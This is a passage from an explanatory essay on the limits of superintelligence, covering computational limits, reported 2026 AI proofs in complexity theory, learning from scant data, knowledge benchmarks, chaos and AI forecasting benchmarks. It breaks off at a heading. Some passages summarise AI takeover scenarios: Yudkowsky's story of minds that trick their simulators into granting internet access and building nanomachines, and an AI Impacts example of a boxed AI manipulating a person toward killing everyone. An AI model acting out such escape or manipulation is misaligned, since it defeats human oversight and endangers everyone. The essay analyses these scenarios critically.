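- Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. A one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second.
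- Bremermann's limit caps the speed of a computer of a given mass at about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. The figure is the speed of light squared divided by Planck's constant.
- The Bekenstein bound caps the information that fits in a given space with a given energy. One kilogram inside a sphere of ten centimetres' radius could hold at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

These limits are extremely high. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain, and Bremermann's limit for one kilogram of matter is more than 10^34 times that. A machine a billion billion times slower than the limit would still, on his estimate, have the computing power of more than a million billion brains.

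But even a computer at Bremermann's limit could not search very far by brute force. Suppose a problem consists of yes-or-no choices, so that n choices give 2^n options, and suppose generously that testing an option takes a single operation. In a year, a one-kilogram computer at the limit could test about 4.3 × 10^57 options, or about 2^191, which is enough for 191 choices. A computer a thousand times more powerful could handle 201, because a thousand is about 2^10. A computer at the limit with the mass of the Earth could handle about 274.

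A hospital assigning each of 300 nurses to either the day or the night shift has 2^300 possible rotas. The Earth-sized computer would take over sixty million years to check them all. Hospitals still produce workable rotas every month without checking every possibility.

Better methods help far more than better hardware here. If someone finds a way to solve the problem in 2^(n/2) steps, the one-kilogram computer can handle 382 choices instead of 191, which is more than the Earth-sized computer can handle by brute force. Quantum computers could in principle achieve a similar speedup on search problems. How much cleverness can help a machine therefore depends largely on which shortcuts exist.

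### Which shortcuts exist

The central question about shortcuts, known as P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³, rather than like 2^n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Given a list of 300 Facebook users, you can easily check whether they are all friends with one another, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one. They are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

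If P equals NP and the fast method is practical, a superintelligence that found it could do many things that now look impossible, such as proving nearly any theorem that has a reasonably short proof. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly settled the question, but AI systems have changed much of the area around it in the past two months.

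The biggest surprise came in late October, when OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. It said that the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Researchers had based hundreds of results about the hardness of other problems on this assumption. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new running time is about

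2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent still grows with n, but slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make the hypothesis false. Human researchers soon found simpler arguments. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page argument by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively while working it out.

The improvement is tiny in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. For general 3-SAT, the problem needed about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, which Majdoddin's improvements reduced to 2^(8.6 billion). The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm of the same general design can beat the older methods on problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables,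 so better engineering won't make the method useful.

Most of the hardness results that relied on the refuted hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can be based on an older and more cautious conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. This conjecture rules out any method that takes, for instance, 2^(L^0.99) steps on a problem of length L, and the new algorithms are not nearly that fast.

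AI has also proved that some shortcuts don't exist. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP and VNP are different. This is the algebraic version of P versus NP, and theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s. The result means, roughly, that the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers, has no efficient formula built from addition and multiplication, although the very similar determinant does. The next day OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two n × n grids of numbers grows as n^2.25, to within factors smaller than any power of n. The schoolbook method takes n³ steps. OpenAI had found a method with an exponent of 2.25 in October, and the proof shows that no superintelligence will find one with a lower exponent.

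Experts disagree about how close a proof that P does not equal NP is. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson was 97% confident that the statement is true. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that his confidence fell to 95% after the October refutation and rose to 96% after the result on VP and VNP. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". In Computational Complexity, he compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the Moon. Fortnow admits that he failed to foresee how soon AI would find the proofs in research papers, so his forecast deserves some caution. But he has a substantive reason for it: a proof would have to rule out every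 possible fast algorithm, including every possible neural network, and nobody has a good approach to doing that.

Undecidable problems would be out of reach even if P equaled NP. No machine can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the same goes for almost any other question about what programs do in the long run. So a superintelligence couldn't have a universal test for whether a program is safe to run. It could still settle many individual cases, as programmers do when they prove that a particular piece of software works. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Researchers have designed a simple computing machine, with 745 internal states, that will run forever if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, but those axioms can't be used to prove that it will.

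### How often the limits matter

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh used computational complexity to argue against runaway AI. He pointed out that even exponential growth in computing power is not enough to overcome problems whose difficulty grows exponentially or faster. If computing power doubles every year and each extra choice doubles the work, the machine can handle only one more choice each year. Walsh still expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, and was arguing only against an intelligence explosion.

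The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replies to arguments of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Complexity results usually concern the hardest cases, exact answers and guaranteed success, and a machine can often do without these. The results also apply to people, so they don't tell us how far ahead of humans a machine could get, and even a small advantage can be enough to win a contest. A similar argument would wrongly imply that humans could never be much more capable than worms.

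Plenty of evidence suggests that good approximations are common. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Yet for a map of 1.9 million towns, researchers have found a route that they can prove is within 0.05% of the shortest. Chess has roughly 10^120 possible games, too many for the Earth-sized computer to list in a year, but the chess program Stockfish beats every human without listing them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that "we are running out of examples" of real-world problems for which we would still need P to equal NP.

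Walsh anticipated some of this reply. He accepted that much of complexity theory is about worst cases, but argued that approximate methods have limits too. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, included in OpenAI's October 2026 release, partly supports him. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the conjecture implies that, for a range of optimisation problems, guaranteeing even slightly better results than a well-known approximation method is NP-hard. One of these problems is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The known method guarantees about 88% of the maximum number of links. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee more, even one devised by a superintelligence. But this limit also applies only to guarantees, and ordinary methods already do better than 88% on most of the networks people care about.

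Limits on computing matter in practice most clearly in cryptography, because people design codes so that typical cases are hard, not just the worst ones. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values. For an ordinary computer at room temperature, Landauer's principle implies that just counting through them would take more energy than the Sun gives out in 10^22 years. A superintelligence that wanted to read a message encrypted with such a key would have to steal the key or find a flaw in the code, and it might find one. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies already hold unpublished breakthroughs in cryptography, though he isn't confident about what they are. But *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that no AI has publicly broken a widely used modern code.

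The limits rule out literal omniscience and omnipotence, along with certain specific feats such as guessing a 256-bit key. We can infer much less from them about the feats that people usually argue over. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their list doesn't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a complete human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate and wildlife. The list does include some practical obstacles, such as imprecise measurements and experiments that nobody can speed up. But to find out whether a treatment could stop ageing, we would have to know how bodies age and which parts of the process drugs or surgery can affect, and we can't learn that from theorems about computers.

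## Learning from little evidence and from everything written

To cure ageing, a machine would have to learn how bodies age, either by making new observations or by using what people already know. In the scenarios, a superintelligence has a huge advantage at both. It would need very little new evidence, because it would infer far more than people do from each observation, and it would absorb everything humanity has already learned. These are separate claims, since a machine could know every book by heart and still be slow to learn anything new.

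### The falling apple

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for extreme data efficiency in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star per second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes can be read as ones and zeros, and they form a message of about half a megabyte that stops after a month and a half.

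Scientists notice that the bits come in groups of 32 and that the message roughly repeats itself every 512 groups, and they infer that it must be a grid. After years of work, two theories survive. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as the output of a simple computer program. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check whether the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid forces a major revision, but by the fifth the theory's predictions are almost exactly right.

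The senders are not very intelligent, and they are running Earth as a simulation. Humans, who have ages to think between the aliens' gestures, trick them into providing internet access and then into mixing vials of proteins that assemble into tiny machines. The takeover lasts three days in the aliens' time, which is half a billion years for the humans. Yudkowsky wants readers to imagine an AI in the humans' place and themselves in the aliens'.

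Yudkowsky made his claim about the apple and the webcam in this story. He wrote that a superintelligence would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the time it had seen "the third frame of a falling apple". General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be a hypothesis, and "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He thought a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

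The story makes this feel plausible, but its characters start with centuries of mathematics and physics and a universe of their own to compare with the message. Even so, after ten years of thought, a planet full of geniuses still had two theories and needed new data to choose between them.

### What three frames contain

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the claim step by step. The physicist took it to mean that the machine would deduce the theories from the images, not just write down the equations, which a monkey at a typewriter could in principle do.

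titotal assumes that the machine can work out how the image file encodes a picture, while warning that it might not, and then concedes quite a lot. The first image rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly before the second, points near its middle shift more than points near its edge, and some of its surface disappears on one side while new surface appears on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up.

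After that, each frame adds less. Suppose the webcam takes thirty frames a second and somebody drops the apple at the first one. It will have fallen about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 by the third. These three positions give a rough estimate of the apple's acceleration, but they can't show that it is constant, because any three positions fit a path of constant acceleration. The machine would need a fourth frame to test that, and by the twenty-first it would have little left to learn about the fall.

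It also wouldn't have seen masses attracting each other. Two apples dropped side by side don't visibly move closer together as they fall. To a mind that has never heard of the Earth, this is slight evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10^(−12) newtons, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. A light breeze pushes several billion times harder. Averaging over many videos might not help, because air flowing around the apples could also push them together. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s, he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

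Many other theories fit the video equally well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull everything equally, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10^25 times heavier than the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres away. A machine that had thought of attraction between masses could easily imagine a large one out of shot. It might also guess that the force weakens with the square of the distance, as many influences do when they spread out in three dimensions. But it couldn't check this guess, because gravity near the ground weakens by only about three parts in ten million for each metre of height.

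Relativity is even harder to infer. For a falling apple, its predictions differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion. Astronomers found evidence for it in the orbit of Mercury, which turns 43 arcseconds more per century than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). They also photographed stars during an eclipse and found that the Sun had bent their light by 1.75 arcseconds. titotal argues that a machine without such data has no reason to consider relativity, because simpler physics explains everything it has seen.

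titotal illustrated the article with a photograph-like apple and a field of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither theory of gravity.

### Is Newton's theory really simpler?

titotal's appeal to simplicity is the easiest step to dispute. Relativity is much harder to calculate with than Newton's theory, but Solomonoff's rule from the previous section measures how long a theory takes to state, not how long it takes to use. In the language of curved geometry, Einstein's equations fit on one line. A mind as familiar with that geometry as people are with the flat kind might find the two theories about equally simple, and nothing in the video would count against either. Yudkowsky's actual wording is then defensible.

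But a machine that lists every short theory will have relativity on its list before the webcam is switched on, so the apple contributes very little. To predict the picture, a hypothesis must also describe a camera, a planet, a light source and an apple, which may take far more bits than the laws of physics. A machine that preferred hypotheses that were short overall might accept odd laws if they made the rest of the description shorter.

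A more ingenious defence starts from the fact that apples, and the people who built the camera, couldn't exist without chemistry. A machine with enough computing power could work out which simple laws allow for both, and those laws might well include relativity. It's hard to rule this out for an ideal reasoner with no limit on computation, but simulating whole universes to find the ones that contain apples is not a promising method for a machine that somebody could build. The machine also couldn't rule out that its apple was a drawing, which could exist without the chemistry a real apple needs.

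### Counting the evidence

Each bit of evidence can halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so choosing among N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object from a million, and 33 can pick out one person from everyone alive. *That Alien Message* accepts that, on average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

Within that limit, better reasoning can greatly reduce the data needed. To narrow a billion hypotheses to one, an ideal reasoner that eliminates half of those remaining with each observation needs 30 observations. A reasoner that eliminates only a quarter needs 73, and one that eliminates a thousandth needs more than 20,000. If people are more like the last of these, a machine could learn hundreds of times faster than they do from the same evidence.

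Three high-definition frames contain about 150 million bits before compression, which sounds like plenty. What matters, though, is how many of them the rival theories predict differently. For two theories A and B and some data D,

log₂(odds of A over B after D) = log₂(odds before D) + log₂[P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

If both theories give the picture the same probability, the last term is log₂ 1, which is zero. The machine has received 150 million bits without learning anything about which theory is right.

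The theories of Newton and Einstein don't give quite the same probability, so we can estimate how much video it would take. In the third frame they disagree about the apple's position by at most about 2 × 10^(−11) metres, a fifth of the width of a hydrogen atom. Suppose the camera can locate the apple to within a tenth of a millimetre. For a disagreement δ and random errors of typical size σ, each measurement gives on average

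δ² / (2σ² ln 2) ≈ 3 × 10^(−14) bits.

If the machine began by thinking Newton's theory a million times more likely than the other theory, it would need 20 bits of evidence to consider them equally likely. That would take about 700 trillion measurements, or over 700,000 years of video at thirty measurements a second. This estimate favors the machine by assuming that it already knows the exact strength of gravity. Otherwise, it could explain the discrepancy by adjusting Newton's figure very slightly.

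Thinking for longer doesn't add to the evidence in the video. It can produce a new theory or reveal an unnoticed prediction of an old one, and that can be extremely valuable. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit since 1859, but Einstein didn't explain it until 1915. A much better mind might have explained it decades earlier, but it would have needed the astronomers' tables. Einstein also relied on decades of experiments with electricity and light.

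titotal accepts that a real AGI would be nothing like as short of data as the machine with the apple. It would have instruments, and it could read.

### How much models remember

Developers train language models on much of what people have published, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how much of it the models retain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A software agent used authoritative sources to draft questions that were meant to be answerable only by experts. For one question, on the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, the right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct. Models can't look anything up and are told that declining to answer is better than answering incorrectly.

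The scoring follows the same principle. If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model declines a questions, then

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

Scores range from −100 for a model that is always wrong to 100 for one that is always right. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score in November 2025, 4.8, after answering 36% of questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude (39%), but its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered incorrectly, was 81%. General ability was a poor guide to results. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked low on general tests, did better than the newer Kimi K2 Thinking.

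Models soon improved. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, a record at the time. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, so its index didn't rise. The highest index Artificial Analysis lists for the old questions is 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

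By then many of the questions had become too easy to separate the leading models. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which dropped those questions and the 600 it had published, since developers could have trained on the published ones. It also corrected ambiguous or wrong questions and added new ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across versions.

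On the new questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% right and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A model can also keep its rate low by declining nearly every question on which it is uncertain, and the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

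The best models can answer 79% of specialist questions on 42 topics from memory. Hardly anyone could do that, so their breadth of knowledge is already superhuman. But the test covers only published facts that fit in a short answer, so the score doesn't mean that they know 79% of everything.

### What search adds

A model with a search tool can look up the heating value of coal coke instead of remembering it, and can find out what happened this morning, after its training ended. Search makes memory less important, but a model still needs to know enough to search well. The benchmark's launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about "MCP". In context this clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, but a model that had never come across the protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence"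 and learn nothing useful.

The model also has to detect when it needs to search. Hallucination is a problem even for a model that can search the whole internet, because a model that is confident of a wrong answer has no reason to check it. Some of what it finds will be false, and a machine that had read everything would have read many mistakes. It would have to work out which of two contradictory sources was right.

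### What nobody has written down

Search can't retrieve what people have kept secret, but some secrets are easier than others to work out from public information. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design a bomb from public sources, and within three years they had a credible design. They could do this because the design followed from published physics. A random password can't be worked out by reading, because nothing else determines it. Many trade secrets fall between these cases. The settings that make a chip factory work depend on known physics, but engineers found them by trial and error, and a newcomer might have to repeat many of the trials.

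Other knowledge stays unwritten because the people who have it can't put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists balance by steering towards the side they are falling to, but few could explain this, and explaining it to a child won't teach the child to ride. Scientists have skills like this too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

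Machines can acquire tacit skills, but they need more than text. AlphaGo Zero learned to recognise good positions by playing against itself, without anyone writing down what makes a position good. A robot could presumably learn laboratory technique by practising, though it would use up time and materials and break things. Office work also requires tacit knowledge, since employees learn much of what counts as good work from one another. This may partly explain why no model in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for its staff.

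The economist Friedrich Hayek was interested in knowledge that is easy to put into words but scattered among many people. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) calls it knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, one shipper knows that a cargo ship is about to leave half empty, a fact that will be useless by next week. Hayek argued that a central planner could never gather all such facts in time, and that prices let people act on them anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

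Computers have weakened part of this argument. Companies now record stock, deliveries and payments as they happen, and a machine with access to all those records would know far more than any planner did in 1945. But it would need permission to see them, or a way to break in, and people who knew it was watching could feed it false figures. Some of the facts don't exist until somebody has to make a choice. For example, a baker may not know what she would pay for a second van until someone offers her one.

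### What a complete reader could discover

Although it leaves out secrets and tacit skills, the written record probably contains many discoveries that nobody has made because no one has read the right two papers. Someone who read a paper a day for fifty years would finish about 18,000. If there are 100 million papers, a machine that had read them all could compare 5 × 10^15 pairs, thirty million times as many as that person could. Nearly all of these pairs would be unrelated, but a few would yield a discovery when combined.

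The information scientist Don Swanson found such a fit in 1986. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and its platelets less likely to clump. Others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have thick blood and platelets that clump too easily. The two groups of researchers hardly read each other's work, and Swanson knew of no one who had suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients with the primary form of the syndrome, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

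A machine that remembered the whole literature could look for such links in every field at once and discard most of the bad ones by checking them against other papers. In mathematics it could then prove the results alone, since a proof needs no experiment. AI systems have already produced many new proofs. In medicine it would still have needed the trial that showed which patients the oil helped.

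Reading everything would also let a machine combine weak evidence. If two independent studies each make a theory 30 times likelier relative to its rival, together they make it 900 times likelier. A hundred articles that repeat one faulty measurement aren't independent, and they provide no more evidence than the measurement itself. As *That Alien Message* points out, a redundant message can't convey more than a compressed version of it. Researchers also publish successes more readily than failures, so the machine would have to guess how many failed studies it had never seen. And on some questions there is no evidence to combine, such as what a new drug does to people after forty years, because nobody has taken it for that long.

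## Predicting the future

Nobody yet knows what a new drug will do over forty years, but perhaps a powerful enough mind could calculate it. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. If it could also analyse all this data, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" and the future would be as plain to it as the past. But such an intelligence would need perfect data, because in many systems even small errors in the data soon make predictions useless.

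### Twelve bounces of a pinball

These systems are chaotic, meaning tiny differences in their starting state grow into large ones later. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, illustrates this with a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The table is flat, nothing slows the ball down, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

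Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. They hit its curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Bouncing doubles that angle, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. In other words,

new distance ≥ (2L / R) × old distance = 5 × old distance.

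The next disk multiplies the distance by five again, and after N bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5^N. If the balls start one atom's width apart, about 10^(−10) metres, then after 12 bounces the distance is

10^(−10) m × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 m = 2.4 cm.

This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. A player who can aim only to within an atom's width can't plan beyond about the twelfth bounce, however clever she is.

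Better measurements don't help much. If the starting error is e, the number of bounces before it grows to 2 cm is

N = log₅(2 cm / e).

Making the player's error e a thousand times smaller lets her predict log₅ 1000, or about 4.3, more bounces, no matter how precise she was before. She can predict about two bounces with an error of a millimetre, about six with an error of a thousandth of a millimetre, and about twelve with an error of an atom's width.

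Heninger treats an atom's width as a limit set by quantum mechanics. That is too strict for such a heavy object, since Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow the position of an 80-gram ball to be roughly ten million times more precise. But the extra precision would make only about ten more bounces predictable, and the jiggling of the atoms in the ball and the disks would probably spoil the prediction before then.

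Heninger and Johnson (2023) report in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place. Better data and models could extend this somewhat, but meteorologists generally put the limit at roughly two weeks. Forecasts have improved at a steady rate while the computing power behind them has grown exponentially. Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because the difficulty of forecasting grows exponentially with the number of days ahead.

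### What chaos rules out

Heninger and Johnson argue that no mind that obeys the laws of physics, even one with unlimited memory and computing power, can predict the detailed behaviour of a chaotic system for long. This proves that some skills have a low ceiling, but it applies only to the details of systems that we know to be chaotic. The averages are often still predictable, and a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. In some systems the averages also change chaotically, and then even a statistical forecast fails.

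The implications of chaos for people are much less clear. Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, with errors that grow large in under a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original almost at once. Yet people's behaviour is often easy to predict. You can know what a friend will order for lunch without knowing which of her neurons will fire next. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, but they don't claim to have proved it.

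Chaos rules out stories about superintelligence that depend on predicting a long chain of subtle events. In an example from AI Impacts, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This sets off a chain of events too subtle for any human to follow, which ends with the AI's tiny factories killing everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because an unpredictable detail somewhere along it would change the outcome. AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries depend on a plan like this.

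### Ways around chaos

Skilled pinball players deal with chaos by avoiding it. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper, so it spends little time in the unpredictable part of the table. A planner can do the same. A general who wants to land troops on a beach can look up the tides years in advance and wait for a good three-day weather forecast before choosing the date.

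A planner can also correct mistakes along the way. Suppose the pinball player can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error grows to only about half a millimetre before she measures again, so she could keep the ball in play indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead. Chaos can even make control take less effort, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA used small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon to redirect an old satellite towards a comet.

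Controlling a system requires instruments to measure it and some means of influencing it. People can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but to control it they would have to keep measuring and adjusting it every day. An AI able to do that for the whole atmosphere would already be very powerful.

For many purposes, averages are enough. An insurance company doesn't know whose house will burn down, but it can still set prices and make a profit.

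Humans have built cities and landed on the Moon, so chaos does not make planning impossible. The important question is how much predictable structure people have failed to notice. We can't answer it from chaos theory, but we can compare human and machine forecasts in politics and economics.

### Is human forecasting already near its limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people have little room left to improve in some of the areas that matter most. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They accept that machines can far surpass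 people at chess, where speed matters a great deal. But they argue that trained people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, because the events are partly random and most of the remaining error is irreducible.

The Brier score makes this idea precise. It is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If you give an event an 80% chance and it happens, you score 0.2² = 0.04, and if it doesn't happen you score 0.8² = 0.64. Always saying 50% earns you 0.25. Now suppose that the evidence supports a probability of q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is

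q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Better reasoning can reduce the second term to zero, but it can't change the first, which is therefore the lowest expected score. If q is 70%, a perfect reasoner can expect a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% can expect 0.22, which is only slightly worse.

But the floor depends on the evidence. Polls might support a 70% chance that a candidate will win, while someone who had also read every voter's private messages might be justified in saying 95%. That would lower the floor from 0.21 to about 0.05. So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right only if people already make nearly the best possible use of their evidence and a machine couldn't get much better evidence.

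Their wording also leaves some room for argument. They say the prediction would take some care to make precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for known human weaknesses, such as giving 90% chances to things that happen only 80% of the time.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these, the forecaster also sees the current market price, which works as a probability. If a contract pays a dollar when something happens and costs 36 cents, traders think the chance is about 36%.

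ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Its human standard is the median of the forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future* objected that this is unfair to a single AI model, because the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any one member. Models answer later questions than the superforecasters did, so the institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions.

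For a while, humans were clearly better than AI models at forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models might match the average user of a forecasting site but fell short of the experts. That year the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best humans, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

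Cowen was much closer. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a January 2026 paper by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported adjusted Brier scores of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 run a year later. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, about a year's progress at that rate. If the trend held, models would match them in November 2026.

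Parity with superforecasters probably came sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above them on market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. The institute acknowledged that its human forecasts dated from 2024, and said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

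*Not So Fast* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that the institute compared constantly improving machines with two-year-old results from people who had worked largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, and teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also suspected the machines of copying market prices, since the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. In a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices.

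### Can anyone beat the market price?

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared over 400,000 ForecastBench forecasts with market prices. Of the 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did reliably better once Dominus accounted for the few that would look good by luck among so many. The test was demanding because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the question. But about three quarters of the leaderboard entries would have scored at least as well by copying the older price.

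Other results from the same analysis suggest that the models relied heavily on the market price. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 if they had repeated the price.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to beating the market reliably. On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known outcomes, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. Each would pass an ordinary significance test on its own, and testing them separately is reasonable because others had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, so the question for both is how much they added to what traders already knew.

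The human score also shows that a leaderboard can mislead. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the same scale. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Newer questions were harder for the market, which had shifted the scale.

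### Machines against a live human team

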